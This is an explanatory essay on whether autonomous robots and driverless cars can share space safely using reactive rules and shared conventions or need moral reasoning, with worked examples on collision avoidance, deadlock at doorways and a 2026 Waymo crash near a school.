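# Are reactive rules enough for autonomous agents to share a world safely, or do they need moral reasoning?

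## What it means to say that reactive rules are enough

Autonomous agents are machines and programs that act without a person steering them from moment to moment. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, warehouse vehicles, and software agents that trade or negotiate online. More and more of them share space with one another and with people, and engineers and philosophers disagree about what an agent needs in order to do that safely. Some think simple reactive rules are enough, as long as all the agents follow the same conventions. Others think an agent must also be able to reason about right and wrong.

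Two delivery robots meet head-on in a hospital corridor. Each would drive straight down the middle if it were alone. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how robots get through doorways, hallways and blind corners, calls this kind of encounter a social mini-game. An encounter counts only if every path that one robot would prefer collides with every path that the other would prefer, and does so for longer than some minimum time. If either robot has an equally good path that avoids the other, the encounter doesn't count.

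Each robot needs at least a sensor that detects what is ahead and a rule that stops the wheels when something comes too close. With only that rule, the two robots drive up to each other, stop and stay there, so they avoid a collision but deliver nothing. Suppose the engineers add a rule to step aside towards whichever wall has more free space. Both robots then pick the same wall and meet again, and now the free space is on the other side. Chandra and colleagues attribute the problem to symmetry. The robots have the same role, information and incentives, and without something to break the tie they can get stuck or sway back and forth. A rule to keep right solves the problem if both robots have it. People rarely need to think about this. When two people meet at a doorway, one slows down just enough to let the other go first.

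The dispute is over whether the robots need anything more than reactive rules. One robot may be carrying blood for an operation while the other carries clean towels. A patient may have fallen where they are trying to pass, and a rule for avoiding obstacles will only steer both robots around him.

### The terms

A *reactive rule* is a fixed mapping from what an agent senses now to what it does next, with no comparison of alternative futures. Jenkins, in *Control Architectures*, a set of lecture slides on robot control, summarizes the approach as "Don't think, (re)act". *Deliberation* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the outcomes of several, or by weighing reasons for and against them. *Moral deliberation* counts the interests or claims of others as reasons. Engineers like reaction because, as Jenkins's comparison shows, it stays fast however complicated the surroundings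 get, whereas deliberation slows down with complexity and needs a good deal of correct information. The trade-off is that reaction has limited flexibility.

Reactive rules may still take a lot of deliberation to write. *Design time* is the period in which people write an agent's rules, and *run time* is the period in which the agent acts on them. In principle, engineers could run a planner at design time over every situation that might come up and store the best action for each one. A robot that carries the finished table looks up its situation and acts without planning. Whether an agent deliberates therefore depends on what it does at run time, and clever behaviour alone doesn't show that it is deliberating.

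A *convention* is a pattern of behavior that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do, although a different pattern would also have worked. In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) imagines a road on which everyone may drive anywhere. Drivers must go slowly and guard against whatever the others might do. Once everyone agrees to drive on the right, travel becomes safer and more efficient. The left would have worked just as well, and drivers have reason to prefer the right only because the others drive there.

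The robots that stopped nose to nose were in *deadlock*, a state in which agents block one another and none can proceed under its rules. They lacked *liveness*, the property that every agent eventually reaches its goal. Engineers treat liveness as a separate requirement from safety because a robot that never moves will rarely collide with anything but won't reach its goal. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a control method for groups of robots, each robot checks for deadlock before every movement. It measures the angle between two arrows, one for the relative position of a pair of robots and the other for their relative velocity. An angle close to zero means the encounter is nearly symmetrical. If the angle is below a set threshold, the controller flags a deadlock and adjusts the robot's speed. The method defines "liveness sets", combinations of speeds at which no robot gets stuck, as a counterpart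 to the safety sets engineers already use to rule out collisions.

Without liveness, the claim that reactive rules are enough would be trivial, because switching off a fleet of robots makes it safe.

### Two distinctions that people run together

Whether an agent is reactive or deliberative is a separate question from whether it is moral or non-moral, though discussions of robot ethics often treat reactive machines as non-moral and machines that think ahead as, to that extent, moral. The first distinction concerns how an agent arrives at an action, and the second concerns whether it takes the welfare or claims of others into account in doing so. All four combinations exist, at least as designs.

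A collision-avoidance reflex is reactive and non-moral. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described a simple one in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The robot's sonar detects points where there is something solid. The program treats each point, whether it belongs to a child or a filing cabinet, as the source of a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces to one in the robot's intended direction, and the robot moves in the resulting direction if the total force is large enough.

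A route planner is deliberative and non-moral. It works out several routes from the pharmacy to the ward, predicts how long each will take and picks the fastest. It compares possible futures, but only by how long they take.

A reflex that helps others is both reactive and moral. For example, a corridor robot might sound an alarm whenever its camera detects a person lying on the floor, without calculating what would happen otherwise. Kuipers proposes rules of this type on a larger scale. He takes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's six foundations of moral intuition, which include care versus harm and fairness versus cheating, and turns each into a pattern for a robot to match. The pattern for harm is one party causing another to go from contented to distressed. When a scene fits the pattern, the rule fires at once. Researchers have also built much simpler reactive agents that behave altruistically.

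In the remaining combination, deliberative and moral, a robot weighs harm to others before it acts. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes such a robot, which carries a simulation of itself, its surroundings and the people nearby. An "ethical layer" on top of the ordinary controller uses the simulation to predict the results of several possible actions, including their effects on the people, and chooses one by explicit rules. Alan Winfield, one of the paper's four authors, has tested a rescue robot that works on the same principle.

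"Reactive" is used in different senses, which causes some confusion. When Bremner and colleagues write that ethical reasoning cannot be merely reactive, they are contrasting "reactive" with "proactive". They object to systems that can veto a harmful action but cannot start a helpful one. An alarm reflex like the one just described would be proactive in their sense, but it is still reactive in the sense used here.

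The philosopher James Moor drew a related line that much of the later literature uses. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an essay from 2009, separates implicit from explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. His examples are the warning devices that alert a pilot to the ground or to an approaching aircraft, and cash machines, which must pay out the right amount. They have what he calls "designed reflexes". An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a range of situations, apply general principles to it, and reach a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. Moor's phrase for the difference is that explicit agents act from ethics, and not merely according to it. (His other two kinds are machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets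 its owner to appointments on time, and full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will as well.)

If reactive rules are enough, then safety requires only implicit ethical agents. But an implicit ethical agent doesn't have to be reactive. For example, a navigation program might plan its routes around a school because its programmers marked the area as forbidden. The program deliberates about which roads to take, but its ethics is still implicit because its search uses no principle about children.

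### The argument

The *sufficiency claim* is that reactive rules plus shared conventions are enough for safe interaction, without moral deliberation by the agents. Its supporters seldom set it out in full. A reconstruction needs five premises:

1. Local rules can prevent collisions.
2. Where several outcomes are safe, a convention selects one.
3. Enough agents comply.
4. Once rules prevent collisions and conventions settle conflicts, safety demands nothing more.
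5. Designers can make any necessary moral judgement at design time.

If all five hold, the agents can share a space safely without having to reason about right and wrong while they act.

"Local" in premise 1 means that each agent uses only what it can sense nearby, with no central controller. The premise concerns only safety, so two robots in permanent deadlock satisfy it. Premise 2 covers getting them moving again, which a convention can do without being fair or the best available. The convention only has to select one safe outcome so that the agents do not choose different ones.

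Premise 3 is about behaviour, and how many agents count as "enough" depends on the setting. In the corridor, both robots must follow the rules. On a road with thousands of vehicles, some drivers and machines may be able to break the rules without making the road unsafe, if the others can brake in time. The premise also covers people, who follow their own conventions, often without being able to state them.

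Premise 4 shifts the argument from what agents do to what safety means. Someone could accept the earlier premises and still ask whether a robot that steers round a fallen patient has behaved safely. It has under a narrow definition of safety, because it hit nobody. A wider definition also covers harm that the robot could have prevented and harm not caused by a collision.

Under Premise 5, moral questions still arise, but people answer them. Chandra and colleagues, for example, measure how well a group of robots does as a whole by the sum of φᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is the reward of robot i and φᵢ is a weight for its priority. They suggest a larger weight for an emergency vehicle. Choosing the weights means deciding whose delay matters more, which is a modest moral judgement. An engineer can make that judgement months beforehand, and a robot can then give way to one with a larger weight without reasoning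 about why the weight is larger.

Premises 4 and 5 overlap, and defenders can rely on either. A defender who concedes that safety covers more than collisions may reply that the designers have already written the extra duties into the rules, as with the alarm for a person on the floor. The argument then depends much more on what designers can foresee.

### Who holds the view and who rejects it

The view that reactive rules are enough comes from behaviour-based robotics, which Brooks started in the 1980s. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recounts that most researchers at the time divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. The robot built a model of the world, used it to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. Brooks divided the control system by behaviour instead. His 1986 paper lists eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects (level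 0), through wandering and exploring, to reasoning about how objects behave. Engineers build and debug the lowest layer first and never alter it again. Each new layer can override the outputs of those below, but the lower layers keep running, so the robot still avoids obstacles if a higher layer fails to produce an answer in time. One principle behind the design was that complicated behaviour may reflect a complicated environment rather than a complicated controller.

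This falls well short of claiming that reactive rules are enough. Brooks was writing about how to make one robot robust, not about ethics. His design also included more than reflexes. Level 3 builds maps and plans routes, and the higher levels reason about objects and plan changes to the world. Jones (2011), summarising a paper by the roboticist Maja Matarić, lists reactive and behaviour-based control as separate approaches. Later supporters of simple rules took a more general lesson from the school, that much competent behaviour needs far less reasoning than people had assumed.

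Brooks came nearer to the claim some three decades later, in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*. There he dismisses the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a vehicle must kill either one group of people or another. He argues that human drivers never face such choices, so the question will have "no practical impact" on driverless cars either. The goal, he says, should be to make the cars as safe as possible, and the hard part of that is perception. Yet most of the post is about conventions. Pedestrians near his home in Massachusetts look for a sign that a driver has seen them before they step out, and drivers and walkers wave one another through. He expects people to feel contempt for cars that cannot take part in these exchanges.

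*Do We Need Ethical AI?*, a blog essay from Conscious Entities, states the view most plainly. It argues that truly ethical decisions are very rare, and that a driver who tries not to crash, and tries to minimise the impact if a crash is unavoidable, will deal adequately with almost every real case. Where a dilemma does come up often, people debate it and make a rule, which a robot can follow with no ethical sense of its own. The essay adds that the robot must understand the general context well enough, and it still supports research on ethical robots because that research may shed light on ethics. It responds to a paper by Amanda Sharkey, who also wants to keep moral decisions away from robots but, according to the essay, does so because she doubts that they can understand human situations well enough to be trusted with such decisions. Her doubt is a reason to limit where robots work, but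 it doesn't show that rules will be enough wherever they do. *The folly of trolleys*, a paper from the think tank Brookings, also criticises trolley problems and locates the morally important choices in the design of the vehicles, a position close to premise 5.

On the other side, Bremner and colleagues write that safe behaviour in robots is "clearly essential, but not sufficient". Their first objection is that robots should also respect privacy, dignity and human free will, and be able to justify what they do. A supporter of reactive rules can agree, because the sufficiency claim covers only safe interaction. Their second objection, that a robot must be able to act where inaction would let a person come to harm, bears directly on the claim, because it contradicts premise 4 unless safety is given the narrow reading. Moor writes that to aim only for implicit ethical agents is "to be content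 with too little", and he mentions military drones operating where there are civilians.

Kuipers goes furthest, arguing that robots will have to be capable of moral behaviour to keep humans safe. Agents that each maximise their own reward can leave everyone worse off, and he sees morality as the set of constraints that prevents this. His design still relies on fast reactions, with pattern-matched rules responding first and slower reasoning mostly serving to explain and justify the response. He counts keeping to the right among the moral constraints, alongside the rules against killing and stealing. A robot can keep right without moral deliberation, so he departs from the claim that reactive rules are enough by asking for more than such rules. He also wants robots to signal to others that they can be trusted, judge which others to trust, and revise their moral responses in light of other people's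 reasons.

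## How far local rules can guarantee that nobody collides

Premise 1 of the sufficiency claim, that local rules can prevent collisions, has the most mathematical support. Roboticists have proved several versions of it, which guarantee that nobody collides if the agents sense what matters, brake hard enough and meet only others who stay within certain limits. How useful the premise is on a real road or in a real corridor depends on how often those conditions hold there.

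### Robots that each make half the correction

One widely used rule for groups of robots is *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance*, or ORCA, which Jur van den Berg, Stephen Guy, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha published in 2011. Each robot measures its neighbours' positions and velocities many times a second and computes its next velocity from them. The robots do not send each other messages.

Suppose the two delivery robots in the corridor are discs, each with a radius of 0.5 m. Their centres are 4 m apart, and each drives towards the other at 1 m/s. They touch when their centres are 1 m apart.

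The two robots approach each other at a relative speed of 2 m/s. Each first works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a set time, say five seconds. These velocities form a cone that opens toward the other robot, with its tip cut off because a very slow approach would take longer than five seconds. The sine of the angle between the cone's axis and its edge is the robots' combined radius divided by the distance between them, 1/4, so the angle is about 14.5 degrees.

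The robot then finds the smallest change that would take the relative velocity out of the cone. Here the change is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 m/s, nearly all of it sideways. The robot makes half of this change, 0.25 m/s, and leaves the other half to its neighbour. If it has several neighbours, it repeats the calculation for each one, and each rules out some velocities. The robot then chooses from the velocities that remain and that its motors can reach, picking the one closest to the velocity it would have chosen on an empty floor.

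The halving matters. If each robot made the whole correction, both would swerve too far, find the way clear a moment later, turn back and have to swerve again. With half each, the two changes add up to exactly what they need. If both robots keep to their permitted velocities, they can't collide within the chosen time. (If they meet exactly head-on, they also need a way to break the tie between left and right.)

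ORCA makes a sort of prediction by extrapolating each agent's motion in a straight line. It still counts as reactive because it uses a fixed formula to compute a single velocity from the current measurements.

The guarantee has three conditions that matter in practice. First, the neighbour has to make its half of the correction, and a person walking while reading a phone makes none. The robot's own change of 0.25 m/s then leaves the relative velocity inside the cone. At the next measurement the robot corrects half of what remains, so it may well get past, but the proof no longer covers it. Second, the robots must be able to change velocity almost instantly, which a loaded warehouse vehicle can't do. Third, at least one permitted velocity has to exist. In a dense crowd the neighbours may together rule out every velocity, and ORCA then picks the one that breaks the limits by the least.

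### Filters that limit how fast the margin shrinks

*Control barrier functions*, which Aaron Ames and colleagues developed in the 2010s, apply the rule just before a command reaches the motors. The command can come from a route planner, a neural network or a person with a joystick, and a filter changes it only as much as safety requires.

An engineer first writes a function h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a slow robot near a person, h could be the distance between them minus 0.5 m. The filter then requires that h never fall faster than αh, where α is a number the engineer chooses. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when h is 2 m, at up to 0.5 m/s when h is 0.5 m, and not at all when h is zero. So h can shrink towards zero but can't go below it.

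A car needs a different h because it can't stop instantly. At 20 m/s (45 mph), with braking of 8 m/s², it needs v²/2b = 400/16 = 25 m to stop. A filter based only on distance would intervene far too late, so h must also subtract the stopping distance.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how driverless cars cope with faults and surprises, states the general requirement that the filter must keep the vehicle inside a *control-invariant* set of safe states. From every state in such a set, at least one available command leads to another state in the set, so a vehicle that starts inside never has to leave. The survey distinguishes such filters, which let the vehicle carry on with its task, from fail-safe supervisors, which end the task and bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stopped or otherwise stable state.

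Finding such a set for a real vehicle in traffic is the hard part, because whether a state is safe depends on what the other vehicles may do.

### A following distance worked out

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, deals with this by writing down what the others may do. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

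d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car has a response time ρ, and in the worst case it accelerates at a throughout that time. It then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The first three terms add up to how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. During the response the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs up to 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop. The front car needs at least 400/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

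If we instead assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or harder, its braking distance falls to 21²/12 = 36.75 m and the safe distance falls to 22.0 m. Changing this one assumption nearly halves the safe distance, even though the cars and the road are the same and the proof is equally valid in both cases.

If the assumption is wrong, it can cause a serious crash. Suppose a car keeps the 22.0 m gap and the driver in front brakes as hard as the formula allows, but the road is so greasy that the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stopped car at about 12 m/s, or 27 mph. The safe distance also depends on the response time. With the original braking figures and a response time of one second, it is 56.5 m.

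So the guarantee is only as good as numbers that somebody has to choose. Very cautious numbers aren't free, because long gaps reduce how many cars a road can carry and invite other drivers to cut in. (Who should choose the numbers is partly a moral question.)

RSS guarantees that nobody collides only if every car follows the rules and the assumptions hold. If only one car follows them, that car won't cause a collision, but another car can still hit it from behind.

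In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based guard that uses a simplified form of this distance. The simplified form leaves out acceleration during the response and gives 35 m with the first set of numbers above. The guard sits between a learned driving program and the controls of a simulated car. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks any of them, the guard substitutes the nearest command that doesn't.

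On routes with unfamiliar-looking hazards, the guard reduced collisions with pedestrians from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The car completed 81.3% of these routes cleanly, up from 70.7%. But penalties for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and the car ran out of time on more routes. On familiar routes, the guard made the overall driving score slightly worse.

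This is decent evidence that simple rules prevent many collisions a learned driver would otherwise have, but it is far from a guarantee, since about half of the pedestrian collisions remained. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues note that the guard acts only on information from the car's perception system, and that it can block a bad plan but can't produce a good one.

### States from which no reaction helps

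Farber, Kurz and Pillin (2026), in *Autonomous Motion in Changing Environment, Fibrations and Reaction Mechanisms*, model a machine whose possible positions depend on what is moving around it. They show that, under mild conditions, there is a "reaction mechanism", a rule that answers every continuous movement of the surroundings with a movement of the machine that avoids collision. But the theorem doesn't limit how fast the machine may have to move, so a real machine, which has a top speed and takes time to stop, may be unable to follow the rule.

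The roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama defined an *inevitable collision state* as one from which a machine will eventually collide whatever it does next. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If a lorry blocks the whole road 24 m ahead, the car is already in an inevitable collision state, even though impact is more than a second away. Neither faster reactions nor moral reasoning can then prevent the collision, though moral reasoning could perhaps help in choosing how to crash.

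In 2007 Fraichard set out three criteria for motion safety. A robot deciding how to move must consider its own dynamics, such as how long it takes to stop, and how the things around it will move. It must also look far enough ahead, in principle without limit, because a movement that is safe for two seconds may lead to a state in which the robot can't avoid a collision. He checked several navigation methods then in use and found that each broke at least one criterion.

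Basic ORCA falls short on the first criterion because it assumes a robot can change velocity instantly, and on the third because it covers only a set time ahead. RSS does better. It includes braking, it bounds what the car in front may do, and its calculation runs until both cars have stopped, so it leaves out no later motion. Because the future is unknown, RSS replaces the second criterion with an assumption about the limits of other people's behaviour.

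Even that is difficult around pedestrians. A person can change direction in a single step, and can walk into a robot that is standing still. If a robot had to be safe against everything that people nearby could do, almost any state near a person would count as an inevitable collision state. Sara Bouraine, Fraichard and Hassen Salhi therefore proposed a weaker guarantee in 2012, *passive motion safety*, under which the robot will at least be at rest if a collision happens. A robot can meet this guarantee even if it sees only part of its surroundings. For premise 1, this means the rules can guarantee something about the robot's own conduct, but whether anybody gets hurt still depends partly on the others.

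### How many collisions come too late to prevent

One recent test gives an idea of how often a collision is physically unavoidable. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited a pedestrian or a stationary car into camera recordings from real drives at 5 to 40 km/h. They placed the object in the vehicle's path, where the front bumper would be in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. They called a case unavoidable if no constant braking up to 8 m/s² could prevent the collision.

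Unavoidable cases occurred only at 0.5 seconds, where they made up 22% of the scenes from one dataset and 28% from the other. Rough arithmetic explains the pattern. A car that is half a second from an object at speed v has v/2 metres left and needs v²/16 to stop, so it can stop only if v is below 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. With a full second the limit doubles to 58 km/h, which is faster than any car in the test. (This ignores any delay before braking and the size of the object.)

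The researchers staged every hazard, so these percentages don't measure how often such situations occur on roads, but they do show that braking could have prevented most of the collisions in the test. The six driving models that Theodoridis and colleagues evaluated mostly failed to brake enough. Even in the best result, 62% of one model's plans were unsafe when a pedestrian was standing two seconds ahead.

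Two of the models write out their reasoning before they plan. In most scenes with an added pedestrian, this reasoning correctly mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but the planned path did not slow down enough. Replacing the reasoning with an order to stop immediately helped one of these models somewhat, but it still collided in more than half of the cases. The researchers had more success with a model that plans from a single camera frame and writes no reasoning. They retrained the part that produces movements, using edited scenes in which the correct response was to brake hard. Seeing a hazard raised this model's share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before the retraining and by 41.4 points afterwards.

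That supports people who favour reactive rules, at least for emergencies. The models lacked a reliable link between detecting a person and braking, and training supplied it. However, each model produced only one plan per scene, so the test didn't show whether a model would have braked harder a moment later.

In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) give more detail about which collisions a safety rule can stop. They derived limits on speed, clearance and time to collision from recordings of people steering a robot along pavements. They used these limits as a shield for two navigation programs, each run for 1,839 episodes in simulated buildings with people in them. At every step, the shield predicted where the agent and the people would be over the next five steps. If the program's chosen action broke the limits and someone was close, the shield replaced it with the safest of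 four actions: stop, go forward, turn left or turn right.

The researchers distinguished collisions in which the agent walked into a person in front of it, which stopping would have prevented, from those in which a person crossed its path from the side or from behind.

| Navigation program | Type of collision | Without shield | With shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav | Agent walked into a person | 241 | 44 | 82% |
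| PointNav | Person crossed its path | 455 | 297 | 35% |
| Simpler copy of PointNav | Agent walked into a person | 209 | 14 | 93% |
| Simpler copy of PointNav | Person crossed its path | 344 | 81 | 76% |

The shield worked well against the agent's own mistakes but less well when someone else's movement created the danger. Some of the remaining crossings may have been preventable, since Nukapotula and colleagues label that category "mixed" and the same kind of shield removed 76% of the crossings for one program and 35% for the other. Part of the gap may come from a setting used with PointNav, where the shield gave some weight to the program's own preference because a stricter version lowered the rate of successful trips by 4.3 percentage points.

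An earlier version of the shield looked only one step ahead and only at people in front. It detected people approaching from the side too late, and crossings made up 65% of the remaining collisions. The researchers then had the shield check the closest approach in any direction over all five steps. The improved shield is no longer purely reactive, because it compares predicted outcomes for several actions. That weakens premise 1 somewhat, although the shield compares those outcomes only on clearance.

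Crowding is a separate limit. In a simulated factory with 10 pedestrians, the full system kept about 1 m away from everyone. Collisions began at a little over twice that density and averaged about 2.5 per run with 50 pedestrians. In an earlier mission, the robot hit someone when it couldn't find an acceptable new plan in time because of a dense cluster of people, much as ORCA runs out of permitted velocities.

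More thinking at that moment is unlikely to help. When the same group ran a real robot in an office, the robot's fast layer responded to a person coming too close in a median of 0.22 seconds. Its slower planner, which used a language model over a network, took a median of 18 seconds to return a new plan.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, even though the car appears to have reacted very well. She had minor injuries.

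Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* puts the crash at about 8:30 in the morning. The Waymo car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the federal investigators' preliminary findings, reports that five vehicles were queuing at the intersection. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

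According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car's sensors detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her.

Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever its starting speed. Here the speed fell from 17 mph to 6 mph, so its square fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching her if it had been going √253, or about 16 mph, or less.

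This idealised calculation assumes constant braking and a child who appears at the same distance and stays in the car's path. A slower car would also have reached that point later, when she might have been somewhere else, so we can't be sure that driving 1 mph slower would have prevented this collision. But the calculation does show that a small difference in approach speed can matter a lot. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it came within about half a metre of stopping in time.

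Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo is judging its own car, though it is plausible that a machine starts braking sooner than a person. The comparison seems to assume that the human approached at the same speed as the car. If so, it tests reaction but doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph outside a school at drop-off time.

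NHTSA's investigation covers that question, including whether the car kept to posted speed limits. Santa Monica Next argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had probably just exceeded a 15 mph school-zone limit, but the limit where the girl crossed may have been higher. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had not determined a probable cause in its preliminary account of March 2026.

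Critics of reactive rules can fairly say that the car needed to act before there was anyone to react to. A driver who thinks about how children behave outside schools slows down in advance.

### Caution about hidden people as a rule

Defenders of reactive rules can fairly reply that slowing down in advance can be a rule too. One of the five principles of RSS is to be careful where visibility is limited. Zheng and colleagues express the same idea using safe sets. When something blocks the view, the vehicle switches to a smaller set of permitted states, as if somebody might be standing behind the obstacle. Because this mapping is fixed, the car only has to detect that its view is blocked, not imagine a child behind the obstacle.

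Suppose someone could step out from a hiding place 5 m ahead of a car that has a response time of 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². The car can stop in time only if its speed v, in m/s, satisfies 0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 5, which limits it to 5.3 m/s, or about 12 mph. If the hiding place is 3 m ahead, the limit is about 8 mph. A car that responds in 0.2 s and brakes at 8 m/s² could pass the nearer hiding place at 12 mph. Faster responses and harder braking therefore allow a somewhat higher speed, but the car still has to slow down. Even if it does, a child could run into its side.

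A street with parked cars has a hiding place every few metres, so a car that applied the rule everywhere would crawl through most of a city. Designers can limit the rule to certain conditions, such as a school nearby, the hour when children arrive, or a crossing guard on the corner. In Santa Monica, all of these were present before the girl appeared, and the car had just stopped outside the school. A rule with those conditions could have slowed the car without any moral deliberation.

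The other option is a planner. In the approach that Zheng and colleagues call proactive, the car works out in advance what it would do if somebody stepped out and what it would do if nobody did, then drives so that it can still do either until it knows which is happening. They find that engineers increasingly need this approach when it is uncertain what other people will do, while reactive fallbacks remain the usual answer to faults inside the vehicle. Such planning is moral deliberation only if the designers require more than not hitting anyone.

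Both options depend on recognising the situation, which is where the guarantees are weakest. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers usually manage physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on testing for hazards that depend on what a scene means or that fall outside the training data. For example, an engineer can prove that a car doing 8 mph will stop within 3 m, given its brakes, but nobody has a comparable proof that the car will recognise a school run.

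## How shared conventions settle who goes first

Braking rules can keep two robots from colliding but leave both stuck at a door. Under premise 2, a convention gets them moving again by selecting one of the safe outcomes.

### Two identical robots at a doorway

Suppose two delivery robots arrive side by side, at the same moment, at a doorway wide enough for one. They run the same program and are mirror images of each other. If the program treats left and right alike and makes no random choices, each robot senses the mirror image of what the other senses and makes the mirror image of the other's move, so they remain mirror images after every step. One robot can't enter the doorway while the other waits, because that would break the symmetry. Either both enter and collide, both wait for ever, or both repeatedly edge forward and back off.

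The same argument applies to cleverer programs. Two robots that predict each other's movements get stuck in the same way, and so do two robots that are considerate of each other. If each reasons that the other's errand matters as much as its own and gives way, neither goes through the door. Moral deliberation helps only if it finds a difference between the robots that both know about, such as a more urgent cargo.

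Real robots are never exactly alike, so small errors may eventually separate them, but engineers can't count on that. Chandra and colleagues note that even robots using ORCA, the half-correction rule, can stall at doorways or when they meet head-on in hallways, unless engineers add a tie-breaker or a priority rule.

Researchers tested *LIVEPOINT*, the control method that checks for deadlock before each movement, on two simulated quadcopters, each 20 cm across, that started at equal distances from a doorway 30 cm wide. With ORCA, the quadcopters collided in all 50 runs at the doorway and all 50 at a crossing. With a method that plans a short way ahead within safety limits, they collided in every run at the doorway and deadlocked in every run at the crossing. With LIVEPOINT, both got through in every run, but when the researchers removed only the part that breaks symmetry, they collided in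 every run.

Every method either always failed or always succeeded, so the runs were probably nearly identical, and 50 of them may be little more informative than one. The researchers also adapted ORCA to their own simulator. In each cycle, the program computes and carries out Robot 1's move before Robot 2's, and Robot 2 was the one that slowed down. The robots may therefore have had an unstated convention about who goes first, which matters for premise 2.

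The earlier two robots settle who goes first, the less their speeds need to differ. Suppose each robot has length l and is a distance d from the point where their paths meet, such as a doorway. The first robot has to travel d + l to get clear in the time the second takes to travel d, so it must go at least (d + l)/d times as fast. That is twice as fast if they are one body length away, but only 10% faster if they are ten body lengths away.

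Engineers have several ways to break the tie. Each robot could toss a coin every second and go on heads. If both get heads, both start forward and have to brake. The tosses differ half the time, so the robots need two tosses on average, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten is 1 in 1,024. The robots could also go in order of arrival, follow a fixed ranking, or bid for the right to go, though bidding requires them to communicate.

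One hybrid method uses ORCA in open space and switches to planning when a robot's average speed drops too low. The robots nearby then share their positions. Each builds the same small map of the jam and runs the same planning program on it, so they all arrive at the same plan without a leader. Chandra and colleagues report that this raised the success rate from 15% to 99% in some tests. These robots deliberate by comparing possible plans, but only about how to clear the jam.

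An early version of the survey by Chandra and colleagues compared this hybrid with a learned method and a method that makes robots pass in an order set by a fixed rule. All three got the robots through doorways, hallways and intersections in every run. The fixed rule produced the highest flow through the doorway, scoring 1.13 against 0.08 for the learned method and 0.02 for the hybrid. The gap is so wide that differences in set-up may explain some of it. According to the survey, fixed orders also have a drawback, since a fast robot with a low rank may have to brake suddenly for a slow one.

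### Why keeping right needs no moral reasoning

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such arrangements in his book *Convention* (1969). One of his examples, which is similar to the doorway, comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, neither heard from the other. Residents came to follow a convention that the original caller rings back. It would have worked just as well for the other person to ring back, but the two people had to do different things, and they both already knew who had made the original call.

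Lewis's full definition of a convention requires a pattern that people prefer to follow as long as the others do. Almost everyone must also expect the others to conform and want them to. All this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The doorway fits this account if we give each robot a score for each outcome. Each cell in the table lists A's score first, then B's.

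| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

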